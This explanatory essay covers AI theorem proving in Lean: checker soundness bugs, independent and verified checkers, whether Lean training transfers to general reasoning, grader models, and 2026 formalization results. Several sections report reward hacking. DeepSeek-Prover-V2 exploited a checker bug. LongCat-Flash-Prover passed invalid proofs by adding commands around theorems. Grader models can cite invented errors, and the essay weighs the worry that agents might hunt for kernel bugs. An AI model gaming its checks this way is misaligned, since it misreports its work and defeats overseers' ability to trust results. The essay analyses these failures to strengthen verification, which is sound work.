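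The kernel made no mistake here, because the proofs never reached it. DeepSeek's program apparently treated a proof as accepted if Lean reported no problem. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the series, said that version 1.5 judged proofs by Lean's warning messages and that V2 should use the same method. Patrick Massot argued that DeepSeek was mainly at fault for not confirming that the kernel had accepted each proof. Rute notes that even rerunning the kernel on every stored theorem would not have exposed the problem, because the false theorem was not among them. Looking up the theorem by name in Lean would have exposed it.

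The bug had little effect on the main published scores. Tsoukalas ran all 49 submitted Putnam proofs through SafeVerify and they all passed, although Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI had relayed suspicions that they were "nonsense" (InfoQ, 2025). The score fell to 47 after Tsoukalas corrected errors in two formal statements that had made them much too easy.

Ren and colleagues later revised their paper to acknowledge that the small model had used the bug to pass several Putnam problems, but said that the large model's proofs showed no sign of it. One participant in the discussion doubted this, because the flawed miniF2F proof was no longer among the published solutions and the large model's score in that category had dropped from 18 out of 18 to 17. However, the original paper explains that these results came from the whole of subgoal training, in which a small prover filled in the steps. The false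 proof may have come from that process. If so, DeepSeek probably trained on it through expert iteration.

### Why training raises the stakes

Training makes any proof that earns reward more likely, including one that exploits a bug in the checker, whereas a person who found the bug could report it. If 31 legitimate attempts at a hard theorem fail and the 32nd exploits a bug, GRPO gives that attempt a large advantage because it is the only success in the group. The same exploit may then work on many other theorems, more than most legitimate proof ideas would.

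The false statements and impossible tasks in the training data make this problem worse, because a model can earn a reward on them only by exploiting a fault. Developers often leave out theorems that a model never proves, but an impossible theorem "proved" with an exploit would look merely difficult, so they would not leave it out.

Training also involves so many attempts that a model can find rare faults by chance. If DeepSeek-Prover-V2 triggered a fault once in a million attempts, then at 8,192 proofs per round it would do so about once every 122 rounds. Zhu observed that a model needs to write the right tactic only once to find an exploit. A participant with the username GasStationManager expected any model trained by reinforcement learning to use such exploits, because it cannot tell from the reward whether a proof is correct or an exploit.

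It is therefore a little surprising that only one of DeepSeek's 439 published miniF2F solutions used the bug, which could have "solved" far more problems. Leni Aniva suggested that training had not gone on long enough for the model to learn to rely on it. The bug also required two unrelated elements in the same proof, which may have kept it uncommon.

There is little public evidence of such faults from other projects. Rute recalled that work on an earlier prover, Graph2Tac, had run into an axiom of `False` that the team had not taken care to check for. The scarcity of evidence doesn't show that such faults are rare in training, because a developer with weak checks might never notice a prover exploiting them. DeepSeek's case came to light only because the company published the proofs.

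### The kernel bugs of 2026

In the many years before 2026, people had found very few soundness bugs in the Lean kernel, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). AI models then became very good at finding them, and a short spike of discoveries followed in Lean's kernel, in independent Lean checkers and in other proof assistants. Breitner works on Lean and helped with the repairs.

On 22 July, Lean's developers released a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), exploiting the bug required malicious code running in the same process as the kernel. Comparator was a sufficient defence, and such code could already get a bad proof accepted in more direct ways.

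Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Kumar's disproof contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it, but it was not valid.

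The fault was in how the kernel handled inductive types, which define a kind of object by listing the ways to build one. A tree, for example, can be a node with a list of smaller trees attached. This definition is *nested*, because the type of trees appears inside the list type. The kernel translates nested definitions into a simpler form, and during this step it failed to check arguments for parameters that a definition declares but never uses. As a result, it could accept a proof of `False`.

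Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz disproof to a small proof of `False` on 28 July and reported the bug. The team of Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, pushed a fix an hour after the report, and Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements. De Moura also wrote a postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

More worryingly, the disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* could not explain this at the time. Nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but it had another one. According to Lean's notes on the fix, Kumar had shown that one proof could exploit both bugs.

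Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, included more repairs. Its release notes list five confirmed soundness bugs, including the two already fixed in July, and several precautionary changes. Two of the five could let a false proof past comparator unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda. Machine Logic points out that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

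These discoveries led some people to worry that an AI agent, asked for a difficult proof, might quietly look for a bug in the checker instead. Breitner calls this concern theoretical. He has not seen an agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless somebody explicitly asked it to, though he has seen publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is a partial counterexample, because it exploited a bug without being asked to. It did so because training reinforced whichever of its proofs happened to be accepted, not because it was an agent searching Lean for weaknesses. Its exploit also depended on a fault outside the kernel. Breitner's observation is therefore more reassuring about how agents have behaved so far than about what training might produce. GPT-5.6 Sol has already helped a person find a kernel bug, so at least some models have much of the ability they would need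 for such an exploit.

### What the independent and verified checkers add

Checkers other than the official kernel can check a proof exported from Lean. Slides from Lean (2026) list several, including nanoda and nanobruijn, both written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean. Anyone can submit another checker to the Lean Kernel Arena, which had 36 by December 2026. If one checker accepts a proof that another rejects, at least one of them has a bug, so comparing their results is a good way to find faults that neither would reveal on its own.

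Using two checkers is particularly helpful during training. If each has a bug that a prover triggers by chance once in a million attempts, and the bugs are unrelated, the prover will trigger both in the same attempt only about once in a trillion attempts. A false proof that only one checker accepts gets no reward, so training cannot reinforce exploiting one bug alone. However, someone who already knows about both bugs can combine them deliberately, as Kumar did. Using more checkers also doesn't help if the mistake is in Lean's logic itself, because they all implement the same rules.

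Breitner saw the real solution as a *verified* checker, one with a proof that it will never accept a proof of a false statement. This would rule out programming mistakes and settle doubts about the logic. Mario Carneiro had been working towards this with lean4lean for years, but the necessary theory was still unfinished in July. Breitner reports a rumour that AI has since completed it, although nobody has published the result.

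Breitner first tried a less ambitious method, in which the checker would prove each of its steps correct as it ran. On 30 July he asked Claude to modify nanoda to translate each Lean expression into set theory and construct the proofs there. For instance, if the checker simplified one expression to another, it also had to prove that both stood for the same set. The method would show that a particular accepted proof was sound, but not that the whole checker was. The modified checker eventually handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use because it had to construct these extra proofs and repeat type checks to do so.

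The failed attempt produced a tool that rebuilds any of Lean's inductive types from five basic ones and proves that the rebuilt version follows the expected rules. This makes a checker easier to verify, because nested definitions like those involved in the Collatz bug are among the most complicated things a kernel has to handle.

Breitner later created con-leche, a formally verified checker for Lean proofs. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people rushed to check it with con-leche. Con-leche's guarantee still depends on its own correctness proof, which somebody has to check with another tool, and on whether the theorem in that proof states the right property.

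None of these checkers can help if the reward program never runs them, or runs them on the wrong theorem. GasStationManager recommended that laboratories build the safest available check into training from the start, even if it slows training. The slowdown need not be large, because the training program has to run the stricter checks only on proofs that pass a quick first one. If 4 of 32 attempts pass the quick check, the program can skip the stricter checks on the other 28. Fixing the damage after training is harder. DeepSeek could remove a false proof from its published solutions, but it would have to retrain its models to remove what they had learned from such proofs.

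## Whether training on formal proofs improves other reasoning

Training a model with Lean's proof checks as the reward may also improve its reasoning outside Lean. If Polu and Sutskever were right that progress in theorem proving is also progress in general reasoning, work on proof checkers causes a capability spillover, meaning a gain in general AI ability from work done for another purpose.

Work on formal proof could improve general-purpose models in three ways. Researchers could devise a method for training provers that others then use on general-purpose models. Developers could add Lean proofs to a general-purpose model's training data. Or practice at formal proof could itself make a model better at informal mathematics, programming or logic. Only the third would support Polu and Sutskever's argument, because an algorithm can suit many tasks that have little in common, and a developer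 may add Lean proofs simply to produce a model that can write Lean.

### Where the training methods came from

The best-known method that provers share with general reasoning models is GRPO, which scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem. *DeepSeekMath* introduced it for informal mathematics in February 2024, and Xin and colleagues used it for Lean proofs in DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 that August. DeepSeek then used it to train its general reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released that April.

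An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well an unfinished attempt is going. Kim and Yun explain that GRPO omits this network and works directly from a reward for the whole attempt. This is convenient for Lean proofs, but the algorithm does not depend on where the reward comes from.

GRPO therefore did not come to the general models from formal proving, but practical lessons about all-or-nothing rewards may have. Such lessons rarely show up in citations. Junxiao Song and Qihao Zhu could have carried them over, since both were authors of the paper on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 and the paper on R1, which came five months later. They were also authors of *DeepSeekMath* and the paper on V2. But DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning mainly on final answers and program tests. V1.5 also gave little reason to favor reinforcement learning, which had raised its score on miniF2F by only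 1.2 percentage points.

Expert iteration originated in work on the game Hex, but theorem provers were early users of it. GPT-f used it in 2020, and developers of general models now do much the same with solutions in English. This makes it a better candidate for a method that those developers borrowed from theorem proving.

Researchers in both fields also train models on problems that the models solve only some of the time. Xin and colleagues did this with Lean theorems, and developers of general models do it with informal problems. This similarity is weak evidence that one field borrowed from the other, because anyone who uses GRPO has a reason to drop problems that a model always or never solves.

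Transfer from general reasoning models to formal provers is easier to document. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter model that a team at the Chinese company Meituan trained to translate problems into Lean, sketch proofs and complete them. The team reused training software and several changes to GRPO from its earlier general reasoning models. Its main new contribution addresses a problem in large-scale training: the software that generates the attempts and the software that updates the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. The new algorithm ignores any text for which the two probabilities differ too much. This method is not specific to Lean, so it could also help in training general models.

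By 2026 developers could train a model to write proofs without a proof checker. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes how NVIDIA trained a general-purpose model to write proofs in ordinary language, using 9,597 problems that the model had solved in one, two or three of four attempts, as judged by another language model. The team largely copied its rewards from DeepSeekMath-V2, in which a language model grades the proofs. Scores rose quickly on 133 separate problems from Olympiads and similar competitions, though a language model, GPT-5.5, graded those too. Such graders make mistakes that Lean would not. But NVIDIA could still improve a general model's proof writing without a checker, and proof writing is the task for which a checker reward should be most useful.

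### Lean proofs in general-purpose training data

Developers usually teach a general-purpose model to reason in two stages. The model first imitates example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then goes through reinforcement learning. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Thinking and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano both learned from Lean proofs during supervised fine-tuning, but their reinforcement learning covered other tasks.

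*Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) describes how Meituan prepared formal proofs for training a general model. The team translated competition problems into Lean and used existing provers to find the first proofs. A language model then wrote a plausible train of thought in English for each proof. The team trained a prover on the results and used expert iteration to collect more proofs. It then added the finished collection to the general model's fine-tuning data, along with examples of ordinary reasoning and tool use.

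For reinforcement learning, the team trained separate copies of the model on science and mathematics, on programming, and on tool use, then merged them. None of the copies was trained on Lean at this stage. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* confirms that reinforcement learning did not develop formal reasoning in this model or in its January 2026 successor.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that NVIDIA turned 580,000 theorems from online mathematics forums into 550,000 Lean statements. Goedel-Prover-V2 had up to four independent attempts and eight rounds of self-correction per statement, and produced 920,000 records of successful proofs, of which 300,000 remained after filtering. Nemotron 3 Nano trained on more than 18 million examples in all, so Lean would account for about 1.7 per cent if training used every Lean example once. The true share may be higher, because NVIDIA repeated small datasets many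 times.

The model's reinforcement learning used about 350,000 tasks, including 121,000 competition mathematics problems, 135,000 multiple-choice questions and 22,000 programming problems. NVIDIA lists no Lean tasks among them. The larger *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reused the same Lean examples for fine-tuning. For the largest model in the family, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) names 15 areas that reinforcement learning targeted, including office work, safety and "math". Formal proof is not on the list, although "math" could include it.

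These companies may have left Lean out partly because they already had a reward for mathematics that was easy to compute. Meituan used a language model to compare each answer with a reference answer, and the model was right 98.8 per cent of the time on a human-labelled test set. A program that compared answers by fixed rules was right only 80.9 per cent of the time, because it had trouble matching different ways of writing the same expression. When a model can check answers this accurately against a known answer, translating the problem into Lean adds a good deal of work and a new source of error.

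Fine-tuning on Lean proofs taught these models to write Lean. The next table compares each with similar models on miniF2F and on three tests that involve no Lean. AIME is a high-school mathematics competition with numerical answers, GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. Meituan and NVIDIA each chose which models to compare against and ran the tests themselves, so only models in the same half of the table can be compared fairly.

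| Model | miniF2F, 32 attempts | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 79.9 | 89.1 | 73.0 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 16.8 | 85.0 | 73.4 | 66.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 43.0 | 91.7 | 71.5 | 61.0 |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking | 81.6 | 90.6 | 81.5 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 26.6 | 92.5 | 80.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 51.2 | 94.6 | 84.4 | 80.6 |

Nemotron 3 Nano solved almost five times as many miniF2F problems as the smaller Qwen model but was only slightly better at AIME and programming, and slightly worse at science. The larger Qwen model solved a third as many miniF2F problems as LongCat-Flash-Thinking but beat it on AIME. In 2025, a model evidently did not need to be good at Lean to be very good at informal mathematics. These models differ in almost every part of their training, so the table can't show that Lean proofs added nothing, but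 any benefit was small enough for other differences to hide it.

The direct test is to train the same model with and without the Lean proofs. Meituan reported no such test, but it ran a similar one for informal science, mathematics and programming problems. It added these to an intermediate stage of a small model's training and compared the result with an unchanged version. The share of AIME 2024 problems solved at the first attempt rose by 27.7 per cent, and the LiveCodeBench score rose by 6.5 per cent.

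Neither company presents its Lean data as a way to improve general reasoning. Meituan describes formal proof as an ability that most language models lack and that it wanted to add. NVIDIA set the amount of each dataset according to how much the model needed to do well at that dataset's task. Including Lean proofs in these mixes is good evidence that developers want models that can write them, but it isn't evidence that the developers saw gains on other tasks.

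Meituan claims in its report that reinforcement learning generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning. If so, models trained only to imitate Lean proofs are a weak test of how much rewards from a proof checker could improve general reasoning.

### Experiments on whether the skill transfers

In *Let's Reason Formally*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) aimed to apply a prover's knowledge to ordinary mathematics questions. They combined two existing models, the general-purpose Qwen3-8B and the 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover, without any training.

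A prover needs a claim to prove, whereas an ordinary question asks for an answer. The system therefore has Qwen reword the question. For example, "What is the smallest whole number whose square is more than 50?" would become "Prove that there is a smallest whole number whose square is more than 50." A translation model then writes the claim in Lean:

```
theorem least_square : ∃ n : ℕ, IsLeast {m : ℕ | 50 < m ^ 2} n := by
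  sorry
```

Kimina-Prover receives both the original question and the Lean statement. It usually answers the question in English before starting the Lean proof, so its reasoning would contain the answer, 8. Qwen then reads this reasoning and extracts the answer. In some randomly chosen attempts, Qwen answers the question directly, without using the prover's output.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 500 problems from the MATH collection and 83 from the AMC, an American school competition. Each system had 16 attempts per problem and got credit if any was correct.

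| System | MATH-500, per cent | AMC, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 85.2 | 79.5 |
| Full system with Kimina-Prover | 89.8 | 84.3 |
| Full system with Qwen3-8B in the prover's place | 88.3 | 80.7 |
| System without the rewording step | 88.2 | 77.1 |

The full system gained 4.7 points on average, and almost half of this gain remained when Qwen replaced Kimina-Prover. The rest of the gain, which depends on Kimina-Prover, amounts to about seven of the 500 MATH problems and three of the 83 AMC problems. Even this part may not come from training on formal proofs. Two different models tend to make different mistakes, so a mixture of their attempts can cover more problems than 16 attempts from one of them. A fairer comparison would have replaced Kimina-Prover with the model its developers started from, before they trained it on Lean.

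As a further argument that the prover contributes something distinctive, Wang and colleagues gave Qwen 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems that the full system had solved and Qwen had not. Qwen solved none of them. But the researchers limited every response to 8,192 tokens, and they report that Qwen typically got stuck reconsidering its work and never gave a valid answer. More attempts under the same limit would tend to fail in the same way, but a higher limit might have let some succeed.

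The largest improvement was in geometry, where the score rose from 27 to 33 out of 41 problems. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because formal training gives the model plenty of practice with coordinates, but they did not test this explanation.

One of their examples does show that a prover can keep its informal ability. They gave Kimina-Prover a question about whole-number solutions of 4x³ − 7y³ = 2003, together with an unrelated Lean statement about a volume. The prover first answered the question in English, correctly showing that no solutions exist by considering remainders on division by 7. It then became confused about the Lean statement. It could just as easily have learned this argument about remainders before its formal training as during it.

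LongCat-Flash-Prover is a closer test of the effect of training on formal proofs, because Meituan trained the model extensively on Lean and then tested it on informal reasoning. Meituan used reinforcement learning to reward Lean translations, sketches and proofs. It compared the model with LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, a general model that shares its origins.

| Test | General model | After Lean training | Change |
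|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 99.6 | 97.7 | −1.9 |
| HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition | 93.4 | 90.8 | −2.6 |
| IMO-AnswerBench, Olympiad questions with short answers | 78.6 | 77.3 | −1.3 |
| AMO-Bench, hard competition problems in English | 61.6 | 62.2 | +0.6 |
| AMO-Bench in Chinese | 56.8 | 57.3 | +0.5 |
| GPQA, science | 80.5 | 79.2 | −1.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 82.8 | 81.8 | −1.0 |
| OJBench, programming | 42.2 | 41.8 | −0.4 |

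The average change is a loss of 0.9 points. Meituan's team concluded that the whole process of formal training causes "a loss in informal reasoning", which it considered acceptable. (The introduction to the same paper claims a significant leap in informal reasoning over the general model, which the scores contradict.)

The losses are too small to support a firm conclusion. AIME has 30 problems, so 1.9 points is about half a problem. The two models were also trained differently, and the team mixed a large amount of general data into the prover's training to protect its other abilities. The losses might have been greater without that data. Intensive training on Lean did little harm when combined with general data, and any benefit for informal reasoning was too small to outweigh the other differences between the models.

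It would not be surprising if training on formal proofs made a model somewhat worse at other reasoning. When NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano on a single kind of task, its scores on others often fell and did not recover, whereas training on all the tasks together improved everything steadily. By contrast, when Meituan mixed science, programming and tool use in one run for LongCat-Flash-Thinking, the results got worse, so it trained separate copies. Training on one task can evidently help or harm another, depending on how developers combine them.

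DeepSeek's provers also did badly at tasks very close to proving, such as telling a correct Lean proof from a flawed one or judging a translation. If learning to prove theorems taught a model to reason in general, these tasks should have improved first. The poor results may be partly because narrow training had weakened the provers' ability to follow unfamiliar instructions, so they are stronger evidence against the usual way of training a prover than against formal proofs as such.

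*Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* reports the most favourable result, using formal checks in a different way. A model reasons in ordinary language while a formal logic checker examines its steps. The model learns first from checked examples and then by reinforcement learning, which penalizes false steps even in the middle of an argument. On six tests of mathematical, logical and general reasoning, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters beat the best competing methods by average margins of 10.4 and 14.2 per cent.

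These margins are large and extend beyond mathematics, but the headline figures compare complete systems, so we can't tell from them how much of the advantage came from the formal checks. The method also differs from training a prover, because it applies the checks to the informal reasoning it aims to improve. The results support the view that formal verification can help train general reasoning, but they provide little evidence about whether practising Lean proofs alone makes a model better at other things.

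General reasoning clearly helps with formal proof, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence for the reverse. GPT-f proved many more theorems after training on ordinary text and mathematics, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did much better when it reasoned in English before writing Lean. Neither result shows that training on formal proofs improves other reasoning.

### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

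A decisive experiment would train identical copies of one base model on the same problems with the same amount of computing, and vary only the source of the reward. This is hard to do because a model normally writes Lean to get a reward from a proof checker and English to get a reward for a correct answer, so the copies would also practise different kinds of writing.

An experiment could have every copy of a model write an informal solution with a final answer, followed by a Lean proof, as Wang and colleagues' Kimina-Prover does. One copy would be rewarded for a correct answer and another for a proof that Lean accepts. Comparing both with a third copy that received no further training would show whether either reward helped.

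The Lean statements would have to express the original problems accurately without giving away the answers. A statement that only claims an answer exists keeps it hidden, but can be too easy to prove. For example, `least_square` follows from the fact that every non-empty set of natural numbers has a smallest member, so a model could earn the reward without working out that the number is 8. The reward program would also have to require the proof to state the number explicitly.

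It would need strict checks against cheating, too. About 80 updates into the reinforcement learning of LongCat-Flash-Prover, the share of accepted proofs jumped. The model had learned to make invalid proofs pass by adding commands and definitions around the theorem. At update 100, the original checks accepted 97.6 per cent of its proofs of 1,024 training problems, while a stricter analysis of the proofs' structure accepted 27.9 per cent. The team fixed the reward and resumed from update 80. Sixteen updates later, the stricter analysis accepted 48.7 per cent.

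This was cheating on a far larger scale than the few false proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2. If researchers had used the original checks in a transfer experiment, they would have measured the effect of training a model to cheat, and might have concluded that training on formal proofs does not improve general reasoning.

After training, each copy would take new tests in informal mathematics, programming and logic. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI for formal mathematics, warns that comparisons between generations of models have to account for changes in training data, prompts, tools and computing per problem, and for possible leaks of test problems into the training data. Using copies of one model would address most of these concerns, but the test problems would still have to be absent from the base model's training data.

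The researchers would also need many test problems. If two copies each solve about 80 per cent of separate, independent samples, each copy would need about 3,200 problems for a difference of two percentage points to be twice its standard error. Giving both copies the same problems would reduce this number, but the 83 AMC problems or the 30 on AIME would still be far too few. The researchers should also repeat the training several times, since two runs with the same reward can end differently.

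The published studies each meet some of these conditions. Meituan used related models and a real checker reward but changed the training data along with the reward. Wang and colleagues gave their systems the same test problems and the same number of attempts but did not train them. Kim and Yun changed the reward while keeping the problems, the number of attempts and the starting model fixed. However, both rewards came from Lean, and they measured the results on miniF2F and ProofNet, which test formal proof. Their experiment could be extended with little extra work by giving the same trained models a test of informal reasoning.

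AI labs may know more about this than they have published. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have disclosed much less about the training data of their strongest models than Meituan and NVIDIA have about theirs, so outsiders can't tell how much those models were trained on Lean or whether anyone has tried training them without it.

NVIDIA has released most of Nemotron 3 Nano's training data and the code for its supervised fine-tuning, so an outside group could test whether imitating Lean proofs improves a general-purpose model at anything besides Lean. The group could repeat the fine-tuning with the 300,000 Lean examples, and then with an equal amount of informal mathematics in their place. Each run would process up to about 210 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the number used in the model's initial training. This would be expensive for a university but easily affordable for a large company.

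## How general-purpose models came to write formal proofs

The version of Gemini that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad wrote its proofs in ordinary language and did not use Lean. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, take this result as evidence that language models can verify complex proofs. Their model, also called DeepSeekMath-V2, later solved five of the same six problems, again in ordinary language.

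ByteDance's formal prover, Seed-Prover, also solved five of the six problems, writing its proofs in Lean. But Shao and colleagues attribute much of formal provers' recent progress to better informal reasoning, which the provers use to plan the formal proof.

### Training a model to grade proofs

To train a model on proofs in ordinary language, developers need a source of reward other than Lean. DeepSeek trained a second language model to grade the proofs. The team collected 17,503 competition problems, had an existing model write proofs for them, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. The mathematicians gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or gaps, and 0 to a proof with a fatal flaw.

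The grader reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives a grade. In its own training, it earned

1 − |its grade − the expert's grade|.

A grader can earn full marks under this reward even if it invents errors. For example, if an expert gives a proof 0 because it divides by zero in step 7, a grader that also gives 0 but cites a nonexistent error in step 2 gets the full reward. The team therefore trained a meta-verifier, a model that scores whether the faults the grader lists are real and justify the grade, and multiplied the grader's reward by that score. The average quality of the grader's criticisms, as scored by the meta-verifier, then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed as accurate as before. The true improvement may be smaller, because the grader was trained on the meta-verifier's scores.

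DeepSeek then trained a model to write proofs. After each proof, the model also writes a critique of it and gives itself a grade. Its reward is

0.76 × grade + 0.24 × (1 − |own grade − grade|) × quality of the critique,

where the grade comes from the trained grader.

| Grader's grade | Model's own grade | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
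| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

DeepSeek trained this model with GRPO, as it had its provers. When every proof in a group fails, a prover learns nothing, but this model earns a higher score for the failed proofs that include an accurate critique, so it can still learn to recognize its mistakes. Before this training, it tended to label its proofs correct even when the grader easily found flaws in them.

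A model can learn to fool a grader that never changes, as Gao and colleagues' experiment with human preferences showed. DeepSeek kept retraining the grader on new proofs. To label these proofs, the team ran the grader on each one many times and had the meta-verifier check the faults it reported. A proof received a low grade if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the harshest reviews, and a grade of 1 if no review found a genuine fault. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely.

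On the hardest problems, the finished model writes 64 proofs and critiques each one 64 times. It then revises the best proofs, producing 512 new versions per round, and stops after 16 rounds or when one proof passes all 64 critiques. If each critique had an independent 10 per cent chance of catching a particular mistake, all 64 would miss it about once in 850 times. But the critiques aren't independent, and the model could miss a mistake it doesn't understand however many times it checks.

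The best evidence that the method works is the marks human experts gave the final proofs. The experts confirmed the five Olympiad solutions and awarded 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human contestant scored 90. The method takes much more computation than running a proof checker, since the model wrote 4,096 critiques per problem before it began revising.

### Using Lean without training on it

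A general-purpose model that can plan a proof in English can also use Lean as a tool. In AlphaProof's training, Lean supplied a reward that changed the network's parameters, so it could affect everything the network did afterwards. When a model uses Lean as a guide, it reads the error messages and revises its proof, but its parameters stay the same and it keeps nothing after the job ends. Lean can also check a finished proof, which affects only whether people believe the result.

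Of these uses, only a training reward can directly make a model better at other tasks. However, a developer can save the proofs that a model completed with Lean's guidance and train the next model on them, which is expert iteration spread over two generations of models.

*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to guide Gemini 3.1 Pro, without giving it extra training in formal proof. LEAP first prompts Gemini for an informal proof, has it translate the proof into Lean, and returns any error messages so that Gemini can fix the proof. If the proof still fails, Gemini splits the theorem into lemmas by writing a Lean sketch, as DeepSeek-V3 did for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and LEAP repeats the process on each lemma.

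LEAP keeps all its plans and lemmas in a shared graph, so it can reuse a lemma wherever it comes up:

```
theorem T     any one plan is enough
  plan 1      needs lemma A and lemma B
  plan 2      needs lemma B and lemma C
```

If LEAP proves B but gets stuck on A, it can switch to the second plan, where only C remains to be proved. A search that handled the two plans separately would have to prove B again.

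Lean can check whether a sketch is valid but not whether it makes the problem easier. In one test, Gemini unfolded the definitions in a theorem to get a lemma, then folded them back and proposed the original theorem as the next subgoal. Every step was correct, but the search looped. LEAP normally prevents this by having a language model review each plan. On the Putnam problem that took LEAP longest, it succeeded in two runs with the reviewer and failed in all eight without it. One problem is weak evidence, but the circular search shows why a reviewer would be needed.

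Kung and colleagues tested LEAP on Lean-IMO-Bench, a set of 60 Olympiad-style problems that experts translated into Lean by hand.

| System | Basic problems solved, of 30 | Advanced problems solved, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 128 attempts | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 128 attempts | 6 | 1 |
| Aristotle, a specialized system, 2 runs | 23 | 6 |
| LEAP without shared lemmas | 22 | 12 |
| LEAP, 2 runs | 25 | 17 |

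Kung and colleagues summarize this as a rise from under 10 per cent to 70 per cent. In their table, though, Gemini alone solved 7 of the 60 problems, or about 12 per cent, when it had 128 attempts at each. Only about 2 per cent of its individual attempts succeeded. The comparison also doesn't hold computing constant, since a single LEAP run can call Gemini many times.

A smaller experiment shows more clearly that Lean's error messages help. Gemini solved 11 of the basic problems with one attempt and up to 20 revisions, compared with 6 when it made 128 separate attempts without seeing error messages. Giving it a correct informal proof did not help, as it still solved only 6 basic problems and 1 advanced one. Its main weakness was evidently writing long stretches of correct Lean, and error messages help it fix mistakes in its code.

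On the 2025 Putnam competition, Gemini alone solved none of the 12 problems in 128 attempts. LEAP solved all 12 within two runs, in a reported total of 822 minutes. Starting from only the Lean statements, it also proved the nine Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus had solved.

These results depend on the underlying model as well as the system around it. Numina-Lean-Agent, another system built on general-purpose models, solved 36 of the 60 Olympiad-style problems when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the proofs and discussed ideas with Gemini. An adapted version that used only Gemini solved 20. LEAP shows that a general model needed no further training to become a strong prover, but it is unclear how much Lean was already in Gemini's training data.

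### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

In August 2026 Claude wrote the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had known since 1995 that the theorem was true, and Claude followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's argument. Formalizing it was difficult because Lean requires every step and Mathlib lacked much of the mathematics that Wiles relied on. A community project to formalize the proof had begun in 2024 and was expected to take years.

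According to Anthropic, dozens of Claude agents produced about 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, more than five times the size of Mathlib. They ran on a general-purpose research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The company's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of theorem statements, much as LEAP does. It also stores a plain-language description of each one so that agents can find and reuse it.

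Humans supplied the one-line statement of the theorem, a few comments on priorities and some encouragement. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the agents usually checked that a statement was true before trying to prove it, which caught several false ones early. They were less good at predicting their own progress. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish proving a major theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished that evening.

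Lean's checks guided this work throughout, since the agents built each new theorem on ones that the platform had already accepted. Lean also checked the finished proof, which contains 29,511 theorems and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two external tools confirmed it. It is not publicly known whether Lean was also a source of reward in the model's training.

The run used about six billion output tokens, but individuals can already do smaller formalizations. In a separate experiment, Anthropic researchers formalized Vinogradov's theorem in three days using three personal Claude subscriptions. The theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

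### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September was new mathematics, which was formalized in Lean afterwards. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how groups of AI agents tried to prove or disprove different versions of the problem. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and found its argument about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model than the one the agents ran on, then took 17 hours to write the argument in Lean and verify it.

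OpenAI mentions Lean only for formalizing and checking the result after the search. The agents could run code during the search, so they may have used Lean then too. The company has not disclosed whether it trained the internal model on Lean rewards. Quanta Magazine reported that the formal check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

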